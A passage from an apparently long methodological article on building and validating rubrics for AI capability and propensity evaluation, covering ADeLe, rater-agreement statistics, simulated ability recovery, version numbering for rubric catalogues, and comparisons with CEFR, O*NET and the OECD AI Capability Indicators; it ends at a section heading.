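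A rubric can also define its levels by something a program can count. For error recovery, this might be the number of steps between the fault and its first visible sign, with one step at level 1, up to three at level 2 and up to ten at level 3. Annotators would rarely disagree. Zhou and colleagues considered generating reasoning problems with a controlled number of components, but decided against it because scales built this way would have no common unit and wouldn't be general enough. Counting steps also ignores misleading symptoms, which can make a recent fault harder to find than an old one with a clear trail. Counts seem more useful for choosing anchor examples than for defining the levels.

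### Levels above human experts

Human success rates become impractical to measure well before the top of the scale. By ADeLe's rule of thumb, one person in a million can do a level-7 task. That is about 8,000 people worldwide, and no study could realistically find and test them. Educational stages end at an even lower level, with graduate study.

Another option is to have experts write the hardest problems they can, but AI systems may soon solve nearly all of them. A very high score then says little about how far a model's ability extends. Suppose all the problems are at level 7 for quantitative reasoning and a model solves 97% of them. On a success curve with steepness k = 1, that would imply an ability of

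7 + ln(0.97 / 0.03) ≈ 10.5

With k = 2, it would be 8.7. To find out how steep the curve is, evaluators need results at other levels, including harder problems that the model often fails. They also need a reason to rate the problems at level 7.

In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) proposes a difficulty scale that doesn't rely on human success rates or current models' results. It uses inverse problems, in which the solver sees what a rule produces and must infer the rule. Whoever sets the problem starts with the rule, so they already know the answer. One example is the sequence "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro", where the rule is to go clockwise around the Mediterranean.

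The difficulty measure comes from algorithmic information theory, which studies the shortest descriptions of data. It is a version of Levin's Kt complexity:

Kt(s | t) = min [c(p | t) + log₂ τ(p | t)]

Here t is the visible part of the sequence and s is the correct continuation. The minimum is over all prompts p that lead a fixed reference model from t to s. c is −log₂ of the probability the reference model assigns to the prompt after seeing t, and τ is the number of tokens (words or word fragments) the model uses to work out the answer. If the prompt that gives the minimum has a probability of one in a billion (30 bits) and the model uses 256 tokens (8 bits), the difficulty is 38 bits. Each additional bit doubles the search effort.

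A valid item must also have only one reasonable continuation. The sequence "a, b, b, c, c" fails this test. If the nth letter of the alphabet appears n times, the next letter is c, but if every letter after a appears twice, the next is d. Neither rule is much simpler than the other.

In an experiment with twelve language models, difficulty in bits had a rank correlation of −0.79 with success on the items. A reference model with only 14 billion parameters was enough for this result. Hernández-Orallo reports that the test can certify items across a range of about 190 bits beyond the reach of the strongest model.

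This is a promising way to extend a scale upwards, but the ratings are only upper bounds. The search for prompts can miss one that needs fewer bits, so an item rated as extremely hard may turn out to be fairly easy. It is hard to know how often this happens for items that no system has solved. Bits also don't convert directly into ADeLe levels. A tenfold increase in search effort is 3.3 bits and a tenfold drop in the share of people who succeed is one level, but there is no reason to assume that 3.3 bits correspond to one level.

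Some error-recovery tasks would suit this approach, because planting a fault is much easier than finding it. Identifying one faulty line among 1,000 equally likely candidates takes about 10 bits of information, and identifying a faulty pair among a million lines takes about 39. Symptoms narrow the search, so the true difficulty would usually be lower. Figures like these could help define levels 6 and 7 for finding faults. They would be less useful for the blood samples, where much of the difficulty is deciding what to save. When a reviser splits 5+ into several levels, only items already at 5+ need new annotations, but the catalogue needs a new version number.

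### When more is not better

All of these scales assume that having more of what they measure never hurts. Before finishing a rubric, a drafter should ask whether a system could fail because it has too much of what the rubric describes. If so, the rubric probably describes a propensity, and annotators need to give an interval instead of a single level.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* provides a formula for this. The ordinary logistic curve gives the chance of success as

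P = σ(a(θ − b))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), θ is the system's ability, b is the demand level and a is the steepness. In the two-sided version, θ is the strength of a propensity, and success requires it to lie between a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂:

P = σ(a′(θ − b₁)) × σ(a′(b₂ − θ)) / σ(a′r)²

Here r = (b₂ − b₁)/2 is half the width of the interval, and a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1 makes the curve steeper when the interval is narrow. The denominator raises the chance of success to exactly 1 in the middle of the interval, and the chance is close to 0.5 at either limit. As the upper limit goes to infinity, the formula becomes the ordinary curve, so capabilities are a special case.

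One item in the paper offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best. A reckless system picks the third option and an overcautious one the first. On a scale of risk aversion, the item's interval runs from −3 to 1. With a = 1, r = 2 and a′ ≈ 1.65, and the formula gives the chances in the last column. The middle column shows an ordinary curve with b = −3, as if more caution always helped.

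| Risk aversion (θ) | Ordinary curve | Two-sided curve |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 27% | 17% |
| −3 | 50% | 54% |
| −1 | 88% | 100% |
| 0 | 95% | 90% |
| 1 | 98% | 54% |
| 2 | 99% | 17% |

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* also estimates the risk aversion of several models given no special instructions. The estimates are −1.34 for GPT-4o, −2.79 for Llama 3.2 and 1.10 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. With the same settings, these models would choose the best option about 99%, 63% and 49% of the time, respectively. These predictions assume that the models can compare the expected values. The researchers used easy questions so that ability would not affect the estimates.

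The width of the interval depends on what is at stake. Suppose a system has to choose the fuller of two pots and slightly prefers red ones. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, that preference may be enough to make it choose wrongly. If the blue pot holds $200 instead, only a strong preference will make it choose wrongly.

Propensity rubrics in the paper run from −3 to +3, with examples at each level, and the annotator gives the lower and upper limits of each task's interval. Level 0 can't mean "not required" here, because it is the balance point between two tendencies. A task that requires an unbiased choice has a narrow interval around 0, while one that the propensity doesn't affect needs an interval so wide that no system comes near its limits.

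There is some evidence that the intervals are informative. For twelve models on six of ADeLe's benchmarks, adding three propensities to the 18 capability demands raised the average AUROC on unseen benchmarks by 0.019, with gains for ten of the models. On familiar benchmarks, the gain was only 0.0015, which could easily be chance. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) have released 28 rubrics of this kind in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*.

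Error recovery passes the test for a capability, because being better at finding and repairing faults doesn't make anyone worse at a task. The tendency to look for faults fails it, because too little or too much checking can hurt performance. An agent that never checks its work will miss the treasurer's mistake, while one that checks every entry ten times may run out of time. If the rubric gave credit for the amount of checking, the second agent's recovery score would be too high. The tendency to check therefore needs its own two-sided scale, with an interval that depends on how likely faults are and how much time the task allows.

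## Testing a new rubric before it is adopted

The error-recovery rubric may seem clear to its author and still fail when other people use it. Four checks would catch most problems. They are in addition to testing whether the new dimension improves predictions on unfamiliar benchmarks.

| Check | What failure would look like for error recovery |
|---|---|
| Raters agree | One rater puts the club's annual report at level 3 and another at level 0 |
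| The dimension differs from existing ones | Recovery levels are nearly always the same as critical-thinking levels |
| Success falls as the level rises | Agents do as well at level 4 as at level 2 on otherwise similar tasks |
| The method recovers known abilities | A simulated system has a recovery ability of 1, but the estimate is 3 |

### Measuring agreement

The share of items on which two raters choose the same level is easy to understand. But it treats a disagreement of one level like a disagreement of four, and it ignores luck. Quadratic-weighted kappa deals with both problems:

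κ = 1 − D(observed) / D(chance)

D(observed) is the average squared difference between the two raters' levels for the same item. D(chance) is the average squared difference when each level from one rater is paired with every level from the other. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

For ADeLe, Zhou and colleagues used a different statistic, r_WG, and counted values above 0.7 as good:

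r_WG = 1 − s² / 2.92

Here s² is the variance of the raters' levels for one item, and 2.92 is the variance if they chose among the six levels at random. When two raters differ by one level, r_WG for that item is 0.83. The item values of r_WG are averaged.

The statistics can give very different impressions. In both samples below, two raters differ by one level on four of ten items.

| | Varied sample | Bunched sample |
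|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 0 0 1 1 2 2 3 3 4 5 | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 2 2 |
| Rater B | 0 1 1 1 2 3 3 2 4 4 | 1 1 1 1 1 1 2 2 1 1 |
| Same level | 60% | 60% |
| Within one level | 100% | 100% |
| Average r_WG | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.90 | −0.25 |

D(observed) is 0.4 in both samples, but D(chance) is 4.18 in the first and only 0.32 in the second, bunched sample. In the bunched sample, the raters never agree on which items are at level 2, and only kappa shows this. In a more extreme case, 80% of items are at level 0 and the rest are at level 2. An annotator that answers 0 every time, without reading the items, gets an r_WG of 0.86 but a kappa of 0.

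Kappa can be low even when two raters usually come within one level of each other. In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, two language models came within one level of each other on 82% of items for prospective memory, with a kappa of 0.15, compared with 74% and a kappa of 0.40 for cognitive flexibility. Prunty and colleagues dropped prospective memory and kept cognitive flexibility, which seems right. But their cutoff was lenient. They excluded a capability only if both kappa and the rank correlation were below 0.30, and half of the 16 they kept have a kappa of 0.45 or less.

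A reviser who reports how well raters agree should name the statistic, because different statistics can give very different values for the same ratings. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of automated scoring of students' written answers, reports several for its human raters. When they scored the coherence of answers from 0 to 3, they were unanimous on only 16.5% of answers. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.30, and the intraclass correlation was 0.85. Much of the gap between these two values arises because that version of the intraclass correlation describes the average of all the raters and ignores consistent differences in strictness.

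### ADeLe's annotators

For each of ADeLe's 18 rubrics, three members of a five-person panel rated each of 50 items. The panel then reached a consensus through the Delphi method, in which raters reconsider their answers in light of the others'. Before that step, the average r_WG among the human raters was 0.83. Zhou and colleagues compared three language models with the consensus and used each model's annotations to predict the success of the 15 systems they tested:

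| Annotator | r_WG with consensus | AUROC, familiar tasks | AUROC, new tasks | AUROC, new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.83 | 0.835 | 0.809 | 0.739 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.77 | 0.803 | 0.764 | 0.714 |

(The supplement prints 0.74 as Llama's average agreement, but its 18 figures average 0.77.)

A consensus smooths out individual errors, so a competent rater will usually agree with it more than with another individual. GPT-4o's 0.86 agreement with the consensus therefore doesn't mean that it rates better than a person. A fairer test would leave out each person in turn and compare that person's ratings and GPT-4o's with those of the others.

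An r_WG of 0.86 is also compatible with a lot of disagreement. GPT-4o would get that score if it were one level off on about four items in five. Some of the actual disagreements were larger than one level, so they affected fewer items than that. The prediction results are more reassuring, because an annotator that gave every item the same level would be useless for prediction. They also show that the choice of annotator matters little above a certain quality.

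The panel members were co-authors of the paper, so they presumably knew what the rubrics were meant to say. Agreement among outsiders would be better evidence that the rubrics are clear. The applied sciences rubric may need work, since agreement was low both among the panel members (0.73) and between GPT-4o and the consensus (0.75). On a question about the results of fertilisation, the panel gave applied sciences a 0 and GPT-4o gave it 4. The panel apparently treated the question as pure biology, so an anchor example on the boundary between biology and medicine might help.

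Zhou and colleagues also tested whether irrelevant changes affect the ratings. They reshuffled the answer choices in 200 multiple-choice questions and had GPT-4o annotate them again. Agreement between the old and new ratings (r_WG) averaged 0.92, which they call near perfect. But that average is equivalent to a one-level change on about half the items, when reshuffling should change none. For everyday knowledge, agreement was 0.74. Annotating the same questions twice without reshuffling them would show how much of the disagreement is ordinary randomness.

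Checking that models agree with each other is not enough, because they may still disagree with people. In *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026), two clinical experts and three language models rated 330 invented patient descriptions. The models agreed almost perfectly with each other throughout, but for one item, in descriptions written without examples or a clinical formulation, the agreement coefficient for all five raters was only 0.10. The researchers attribute the drop to differences between the models and the experts.

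### A test of labels in the propensity battery

A high agreement figure can depend heavily on how closely the ratings must match, as in the battery of 28 propensities that Romero and colleagues released in October 2026. GPT-4o wrote multiple-choice items from each rubric, each with a target interval on a scale from −3 to +3. GPT-5.1 then read the rubric and the item, but not the target, and gave its own interval. Of the 8,374 intervals that a program could read, 30.5% matched the target at both ends, and 83.2% were within one level at both ends.

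There are 28 possible intervals, so picking one at random would give an exact match only 3.6% of the time. But the battery uses just six targets, in equal numbers:

| Target interval | Exact match | Within one level at both ends |
|---|---|---|
| −3 to 0 | 8.8% | 71.8% |
| −3 to +1 | 33.4% | 89.8% |
| −3 to +2 | 52.5% | 96.5% |
| −2 to +3 | 59.7% | 96.0% |
| −1 to +3 | 21.0% | 82.7% |
| 0 to +3 | 7.7% | 62.5% |

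A rater that always answered "−2 to +2" would be within one level on 66.7% of the items. A rater that could identify only which end of the scale was the problem could answer "−3 to +1" for the first three targets and "−1 to +3" for the others, and would get 33.3% exactly right and 100% within one level. GPT-5.1 had no information about which targets were in use, so these comparisons are unfair to it, but the two headline figures still don't show that it can distinguish a mild bias from a strong one. Correlations between the target and rated limits, calculated separately for each end of the scale, would be more informative.

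The results also varied by propensity. GPT-5.1 exactly matched 62.1% of the intervals for cooperativeness, but only 6.2% for psychopathy. For universalism, barely half were within one level.

This exercise tested the labels on the items and did not measure any AI system's propensities. A match means that two OpenAI models interpreted the rubric similarly, but both could be wrong about which behaviour is best. Romero and colleagues say that there is no ground truth and that they checked only internal consistency. They expect any validation to come from how well the rubrics explain and predict systems' behaviour.

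### Is the new dimension different?

The propensity battery also lacks the second check, because GPT-5.1 rated each item only with the rubric used to write it. The battery has separate rubrics for the need for power (seeking personal influence) and power as a value (regarding status and control as desirable). To find out whether the two differ in practice, raters would have to apply both rubrics to both sets of items.

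For error recovery, a reviser can correlate its levels with those of every existing dimension. Noise in the ratings lowers these correlations, so an unreliable rubric can look distinct just because it is unreliable. The usual correction is to divide by the square root of the two reliabilities. Suppose that recovery and critical thinking correlate at 0.70, and that two raters' levels correlate at 0.75 for recovery and 0.80 for critical thinking. The corrected correlation is

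0.70 / √(0.75 × 0.80) ≈ 0.90

which suggests that the two are nearly the same on this battery. Different raters should apply the two rubrics, because a rater who finds an item hard may give it high levels on everything.

If the correlation is high, the battery may just lack items that separate the dimensions, so the reviser should look for such items before rejecting the rubric.

### Does success fall as the level rises?

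For each ADeLe dimension, Zhou and colleagues took the items on which no other demand was higher and correlated the dimension's level with success. The correlation was negative for every dimension except spatio-physical reasoning, and stronger than −0.25 for 14 of the 18. They attribute the exception to the battery, which has very few easy spatial items, and plan to improve this in version 2.0. Their explanation is plausible, but the spatial scale hasn't yet passed the check.

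A rubric shouldn't pass just because success rates fall as the level rises, either. Recovery tasks at level 4 may also require more knowledge than those at level 2, and that could explain the failures. It is better to compare tasks whose other demands match, as in the search for missing dimensions.

The reviser should also check that the levels measure more than general difficulty. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4o a written rubric for general difficulty, the AUROC on familiar tasks was 0.704, lower than the 0.729 from simply asking how hard a question was. A new rubric should therefore have to produce more useful ratings than that simple question does.

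### Recovering known abilities

Nobody knows a real system's true abilities, so evaluators can test their estimation method on simulated systems whose abilities they have chosen. They simulate right and wrong answers using the battery's actual demand profiles, then try to estimate the abilities from the answers alone.

Prunty and colleagues did this for their workplace catalogue, published in August 2026. After the exclusions and mergers described earlier, its 18 new rubrics had become eight dimensions. They simulated 20 systems. For each item, the model subtracts the demand from the ability on every dimension the item requires, and combines these margins m₁ to m_K into one number:

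z = α − ln[(e^(−m₁) + … + e^(−m_K)) / K]

The chance of success is σ(z), where σ is the logistic function and α is a constant. This rule gives more weight to shortfalls than to surpluses. When α is 0, a system that is two levels above one demand and two below the other has a 21% chance of success. Averaging the margins would make it 50%.

The correlation between true and estimated abilities ranged from 0.76 to 0.92 across the eight dimensions. With averaging instead, it fell to 0.61 for information integration and control, which every item requires to some degree. A more serious problem appeared when each system had its own α: the method recovered the shape of the profiles well (0.92) but hardly recovered their overall level (0.12). Using a common α for all the systems raised the figure for overall level to 0.98.

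Prunty and colleagues point out that the same model produced the simulated answers and analysed them, so the test can't show that real systems follow that model. The simulated abilities also seem to cover too narrow a range, since they came from a normal distribution with a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 0.8. When the team profiled six real systems from Google and OpenAI, the average estimates were 5.59 for semantic memory and 0.29 for object permanence (knowing that things still exist when out of sight). Both are more than three standard deviations from the simulated mean, so the simulations provide little evidence of how accurate these estimates are.

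The study also included a survey, with 410 usable responses from employees in six types of job. Respondents chose their five most important work activities and, for each one, divided 100 points among the five capabilities it needed most. The results help in deciding which capabilities to measure, but they don't validate the rubrics, because employees rated importance and not demand levels, and a capability can be essential to a job that needs only a low level of it.

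Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that their mostly text-based battery under-represents multimodal perception, long-horizon planning and interactive tool use, the areas where they think current systems are weakest and differ most. A rubric for one of these capabilities could pass an agreement check on this battery and still be almost untested at the levels that matter.

### Do language models grade their own test?

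Evaluators use language models to rate the difficulty of test items, then test language models on those items. A model that misses the trap in a question may both underrate its difficulty and answer it incorrectly. The failure would then look like a lapse on an easy item, and the estimate of the model's ability would be inaccurate.

Prunty and colleagues reply that the annotator only applies a rubric containing the judgement of human experts, and that models are known to agree well with experts in this role. But the two studies they cite are about judging chatbot conversations, a different task from rating cognitive demands, and their own reliability analysis compares two models with each other.

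ADeLe provides better evidence, since on average GPT-4o's disagreements with the human panel had almost no correlation with its failures. This rules out a large general effect but not a moderate one on a particular dimension, because with only 50 items per rubric, the margin of error for a single dimension's correlation is nearly ±0.3.

Another test is to swap the annotator. If GPT-4o's ratings reflected what is hard for GPT-4o in particular, they should predict its results unusually well. On familiar tasks, the AUROC for GPT-4o was 0.881 with its own ratings and 0.876 with DeepSeek-V3's. On new benchmarks, switching to DeepSeek-V3's ratings lowered the AUROC for GPT-4o from 0.826 to 0.802, but the drop for o1 was larger, from 0.710 to 0.673. So GPT-4o's ratings don't seem to have much of a special advantage in predicting its own results.

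These results make a strong form of circularity unlikely, but they can't rule out blind spots that many models share. Ruling those out requires human spot checks, in which people who didn't write the rubric would rate a random sample of items without seeing the levels the model assigned or any system's results. With 400 items per rubric, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.05, small enough to detect a modest link between rating errors and failures. At the pace of ADeLe's annotators, this would take each rater four to eight hours per rubric. Specialists would have to rate the hardest items, since other people may miss the same traps as the models.

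The evaluators would then predict the systems' results twice, once from the human levels and once from the model's. If both sets predict the results about equally well, circularity is not a practical problem. If the model's levels predict much better, the human ratings may just be noisier, in which case averaging ratings from more people would narrow the gap. If the gap remained, it would suggest that the model's ratings contain information about language models that isn't in the rubric.

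Evaluators can also check a model's ratings against the human test results that Romero and colleagues collected, provided they use the recorded success rates and not the model-based estimates for the world population. If few people can answer the items that the model rates at level 4, its ratings reflect more than its own difficulty with those items.

### Adoption checklist

The thresholds below are rules of thumb, not established standards.

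1. Three people who didn't write the rubric have independently rated at least 50 items spread across all the levels, with a weighted kappa of 0.6 or more for each pair.
2. The model annotator agrees with the other raters about as well as a left-out person does, and a model from another developer gives similar results.
3. Reshuffling answer choices or rewording an item changes the ratings no more than simply repeating the annotation.
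4. The correlation with every existing dimension is below about 0.9 after correction for noise, and the battery has at least 50 items that are high on one dimension and low on the other for each closely related pair.
5. Success falls from the lowest to the highest levels for systems from several developers, on tasks with similar other demands.
6. The estimation method recovers simulated abilities across the whole range that it later reports for real systems.
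7. The new dimension improves predictions on benchmarks that nobody used to draft it, and does so by more than a simple rating of general difficulty.
8. Human spot checks find no clear link between the annotator's errors and the systems' failures.
9. The rubric, prompts, individual ratings and exact annotator model are public, so that others can repeat the work when that model is retired.

A rubric that fails item 1 needs rewriting before anyone works through the remaining items. If it fails only item 4 or 6, the test battery may be at fault, and the reviser can publish the rubric as experimental while looking for better test items. Failing item 7 is a reason to leave the dimension out, however well the raters agree.

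## Numbering versions and recording changes

Once a new rubric has passed its tests and is in the catalogue, two versions are in use. Anyone who reports that a model scores 4.3 for logic then has to give the version number, or readers can't tell which other scores are comparable.

### What a score depends on

An ADeLe score depends on five things besides the AI system. Changing any of them can change the score even if the system stays the same.

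| Part | In ADeLe v1.0 | A change that could move scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric text | 18 rubrics | Rewording the description of a level |
| Anchor examples | Three per level | Swapping an example for an easier one |
| Annotator and prompt | GPT-4o from May 2024, told to reason step by step | Switching to a newer model |
| Battery | 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks | Adding easy items for one dimension |
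| Estimation method | The dominance rule and the fitted curve | Treating ties differently |

The estimation method is easy to overlook when numbering versions. On its project website, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence describes the dominance rule as keeping only items whose other demands are all lower. Zhou and colleagues also keep ties, so the two rules select different items, but both are labelled v1.0.

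The website numbers the rubrics and the battery separately, as DeLeAn v1.0 (for "demand-level annotation") and ADeLe v1.0. This is useful because some researchers use the rubrics without the battery. In *Scales++*, Bean, Seedat and colleagues (2025) applied 16 of the dimensions to other benchmarks to pick small sets of questions that predict a model's full score. They kept GPT-4o as the annotator because the published prompts had been optimised for it. They also trained a small neural network to imitate GPT-4o's ratings, and it annotated six benchmarks in under 20 minutes.

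Both sets of ratings come from the same rubrics but won't always agree, so the version record needs a separate entry for the annotator. Prunty and colleagues' workplace catalogue, for instance, used Gemini 3 Flash alongside GPT-4o. The imitation model was also trained on ratings made under the v1.0 rubrics, so if the rubrics changed, it would keep producing the old levels until someone retrained it.

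### A numbering rule

Many software developers number their releases in three parts, such as 2.4.1, following a convention called semantic versioning. The first number goes up when an update breaks programs that relied on the old version, the second when it adds features without breaking anything, and the third when it only fixes errors. A catalogue can use the same rule, with scores in place of programs:

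- The third number goes up for corrections that change no score.
- The second goes up for additions that leave old scores valid.
- The first goes up for changes that break comparison with old scores.

A reviser can decide which version number to raise by recomputing several systems' profiles from their stored answers under the new version. The revision breaks comparison if it changes any old score, and is an addition if it only adds new scores.

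This test misses rubric edits when the reviser keeps the old annotations, because no scores change even though annotators will rate future items by different instructions. Any edit to text that annotators read should therefore count as a break, unless re-annotating a sample with the new wording changes the levels no more than re-annotating it with the old wording does.

Here is how the rule would apply to six possible changes to version 1.0.0 of ADeLe, each taken separately:

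| Change | New version | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the website's total of 16,308 items to 16,108 | 1.0.1 | No score used the wrong total |
| Add error recovery, and leave it out of the dominance rule for the existing dimensions | 1.1.0 | Old scores stay the same |
| Extend the volume rubric to recordings by changing "read and complete" to "take in and complete" | 1.1.0 if text items keep their levels, otherwise 2.0.0 | The annotator reads this text |
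| Add easy spatial items to the existing spatial curve | 2.0.0 | The curve now rests on different items |
| Re-annotate the battery with a newer model | 2.0.0 | Some levels will change |
| Split level 5+ into 5, 6 and 7+ | 2.0.0 | The hardest items move along the scale |

The condition on error recovery matters because a new dimension can change the old scores. Suppose that 100 items count toward level 3 of the logic curve, and a model gets 65 of them right. Twenty of these items need error recovery at level 4 or above, and the model got five of those right. If the dominance rule now excludes the twenty, the model has 60 right out of 80, or 75%. On a curve with steepness k = 1, its measured logic ability rises from about 3.6 to 4.1, although its answers are the same. A reviser can exclude these items to get a cleaner logic curve, but that change belongs in version 2.0.0.

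Fixing a wrong answer key is a correction, but it changes scores, so the rule treats it as a break. Revisers can publish a list of known errors immediately and save the fixes for the next major release. If they released each fix separately, a catalogue with 16,000 items might reach version 40 within a year, and readers would stop treating a change in the first number as important.

The rubrics, battery, annotations and estimation method can each have their own version number. The release then needs a number too, and it should go up by the largest step that any part has taken. An evaluator can cite the release and mention only departures from it, such as a different annotator. The tools and scaffold belong in the record of each result, because they vary between evaluations that use the same version.

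### Identifiers, change logs and crosswalks

Each ADeLe dimension has a short code, such as QLl for logical reasoning and MCt for critical thinking processes. These codes are most useful if their meanings never change. If a reviser splits critical thinking into monitoring one's thoughts and regulating them, the reviser has to give both halves new codes and stop using MCt. If one half kept the old code, a program that matches old and new results by code would compare two different abilities without warning.

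Nobody should reuse a retired code for something else. A dimension reinstated with the same rubric can use its old code, but if the rubric has been rewritten, the dimension needs a new one. Test items also need permanent identifiers. The ADeLe website already asks people who send in results to include each item's identifier, along with the prompt, the response and whether it was correct, which lets anyone recompute a profile later.

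A change log records the date of each change, the old and new wording, the reason, who approved it, and the effect on the scores of a few reference systems. ADeLe could already use one, because the preprint and the Nature article describe the same version with slightly different figures and terms, and readers have to work out for themselves that the differences are unimportant.

A log is a poor way to look up what became of a particular entry, which is the job of a crosswalk. Part of a crosswalk from the 2019 list of 14 abilities to ADeLe v1.0 would look like this:

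| 2019 list | ADeLe v1.0 | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension and expression | CEc, CEe | Split |
| Metacognition | MCr, MCt, MCu | Split |
| Navigation | SNs | Different scope: the rubric covers spatial and physical reasoning |
| Visual processing | None | Retired |
| None | KNa, KNc, KNf, KNn, KNs | New |

For splits and mergers, the crosswalk should also give the rule for combining levels. Under the maximum rule of ADeLe's broad headings, an item at level 2 for comprehension and level 4 for expression gets a 4 for the two together. The reverse doesn't work, because a combined 4 doesn't show which part was demanding. (Converting ability scores between versions takes test data as well as a crosswalk.)

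### Two older catalogues

The Common European Framework of Reference for Languages (CEFR) has been through a revision much like the one ADeLe faces. The Council of Europe published it in 2001, with six levels from A1 to C2 that describe what learners can do in a language. In 2020, the Council published a Companion Volume with new scales for uses of language that the original scales hardly covered. Some are for online interaction, such as taking part in a discussion or placing an order. Others are for mediation, or helping people to understand a text or each other, for example by summarising or interpreting.

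The six levels kept their names and their positions on the underlying scale. To place the new descriptions on that scale, the researchers had language professionals judge them together with some of the 2001 descriptions, whose levels were already known. The 2001 framework had named mediation as one of four modes of language use but provided no scales for it, so the new entries fit into an existing category. Someone who took an exam in 2010 may have no mediation level, which is different from having a low one. Likewise, an old AI profile should have a blank for a new dimension, not a 0.

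The Companion Volume also added descriptions for a level below A1, called Pre-A1. This was easier than adding a level 6 to ADeLe would be, because learners who hadn't reached A1 previously had no level, whereas a level 6 would take items away from 5+.

Some comparisons between editions no longer hold. The Council replaced the pronunciation scale, which had relied on how foreign a speaker sounded, with one that gives more weight to how easily others can understand the speaker. It also removed comparisons with native speakers from other scales. An appendix serves as a change log, listing the substantive changes to the 2001 wording. But the level names don't show the edition, so a "B2" for pronunciation could refer to either scale.

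O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, has changed its entries more drastically. Like ADeLe, it uses two separate numbering schemes, one for the list of occupations and one for releases of the database. Between its 2010 and 2019 lists, it merged applications developers and systems software developers into one occupation, and split web developers into web developers and designers of web and digital interfaces. A published crosswalk connects the old codes to the new ones.

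A researcher can still follow software developers over time by averaging the ratings of the two old occupations, preferably weighted by number of workers. Web developers are harder to follow, because the old ratings don't show what the designers among them would have received on their own.

The codes caused extra work even where the jobs hadn't changed. Computer systems analysts went from 15-1121.00 to 15-1211.00 because O*NET codes reflect an occupation's place in the wider US classification, and that part of it had been restructured. ADeLe's codes have the same weakness. "Identifying relevant information" is MCr because it belongs to metacognition, and a reviser who moved it to another group would be tempted to change its code. A code with no built-in meaning, such as D07, would avoid the problem. O*NET's abilities were disrupted less than its occupations. Oral comprehension, for example,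 kept its identifier, so researchers could go on comparing how much of it different jobs require.

### The OECD's unfinished update

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators are a much younger catalogue, and other work already depends on them. The OECD released the nine scales, each with five levels, as a beta on 3 June 2025, after five years of development. According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts helped build the scales, and another 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024. The experts settled the ratings of AI systems in November 2024.

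The accompanying technical report contains a tenth scale, for consciousness, which the OECD describes as a draft and left out of the beta. *OECD AI Capability Indicators Technical Report* (Bortolaso, 2025), a summary for an EU website on digital skills, mistakenly counts it as one of ten indicators. A label such as "draft 0.1" on the tenth scale might have prevented the confusion.

The OECD also uses the term "full version" ambiguously. It promised a "first full version" of the indicators once it had collected feedback and developed a systematic updating protocol. But its *Overview of current AI capabilities* also calls the longer descriptions in a later chapter of the beta report "full versions". The overview refers readers to "the full version" for an analysis of newer reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3, and it isn't obvious which of the two it means. *From PISA to AI*, an OECD post about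 the launch, says the next edition will cover those models.

The OECD planned to develop its updating method during the rest of 2025 and carry out the first update at the beginning of 2026. Staff would follow results on benchmarks linked to the scales, search the literature for new benchmarks, and use the findings to write statements about current AI. The OECD's network of researchers would then vet those statements.

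In February 2026, the team still called the indicators a beta in Futurium's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, and listed keeping them up to date as one of its two priorities for the year. In June, the project's page, OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, listed only one publication from 2026, which wasn't a new edition. The latest ratings listed were then about 19 months old and predated both o3 and the agents released in 2025.

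The OECD should number the scales and the ratings separately in its update. A new rating on an unchanged scale is evidence of progress in AI, but a change to the scale can change a rating even if AI has not improved. Some scales may need to change. The knowledge scale requires AI to overcome hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up, only at level 5, whereas the metacognition scale puts critical evaluation of knowledge at level 3. The OECD says that future versions may have to harmonise this. It also rated language models at level 3 for language after placing them right at the threshold between levels 2 and 3, partly because they hallucinate. A slightly stricter description of level 3 could move them down to 2.

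The choice of systems also affects the ratings. The OECD gave AI a 2 for problem solving because of symbolic systems, which follow explicit rules, while language models were at level 1. It gave AI a 3 for creativity because of AlphaZero, Google's game-playing program. If a later edition rated the best single system instead, some ratings could fall even though AI had improved.

### Why dependants must cite a version

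The project's 2026 list had one publication, a measure of how exposed occupations are to AI, which the OECD published on 26 May. It compares the level each occupation requires on the nine scales with the level AI has reached, and expresses the difference as an "AI Capability Gap index". A small gap means high exposure. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* stresses that high exposure is not a prediction of job losses.

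Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* reports that the measure covers roughly 900 occupations. Office and administrative work has the smallest gap of any major group, at 0.8, and community and social services have the largest, at 6.4. If AI gained one level in the cognitive capabilities, high exposure would spread to computing, mathematics, business and finance, and parts of management and the life sciences. A change in wording could also move a rating by up to about one level.

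Suppose the index adds up AI's shortfalls, and a job requires level 4 for language and level 3 for problem solving, with AI already meeting its other requirements. With the November 2024 ratings of 3 and 2, the gap is 2. If AI gains a level on both scales, the gap falls to zero. If the OECD instead tightens the language scale so that the same models drop to level 2, the gap grows to 3, although neither the job nor the models have changed. The job's language requirement might need a new rating too, since it refers to the same scale.

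The OECD's abstract compares occupations with "current AI systems" without dating them. If the measure uses the November 2024 ratings, those ratings were 18 months old when it appeared. The measure probably also depends on O*NET, since the OECD's *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* had proposed using O*NET's occupations for this kind of mapping. Anyone comparing the 2026 gaps with later ones will therefore need to know the edition of the scales, the date of the ratings and the version of the occupation list. The index's name may also have changed. Bortolaso describes an "AI Catch-Up Index" in the earlier technical report that also links the scales to occupations, and a change log could show whether the gap index replaced it.

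### Who decides

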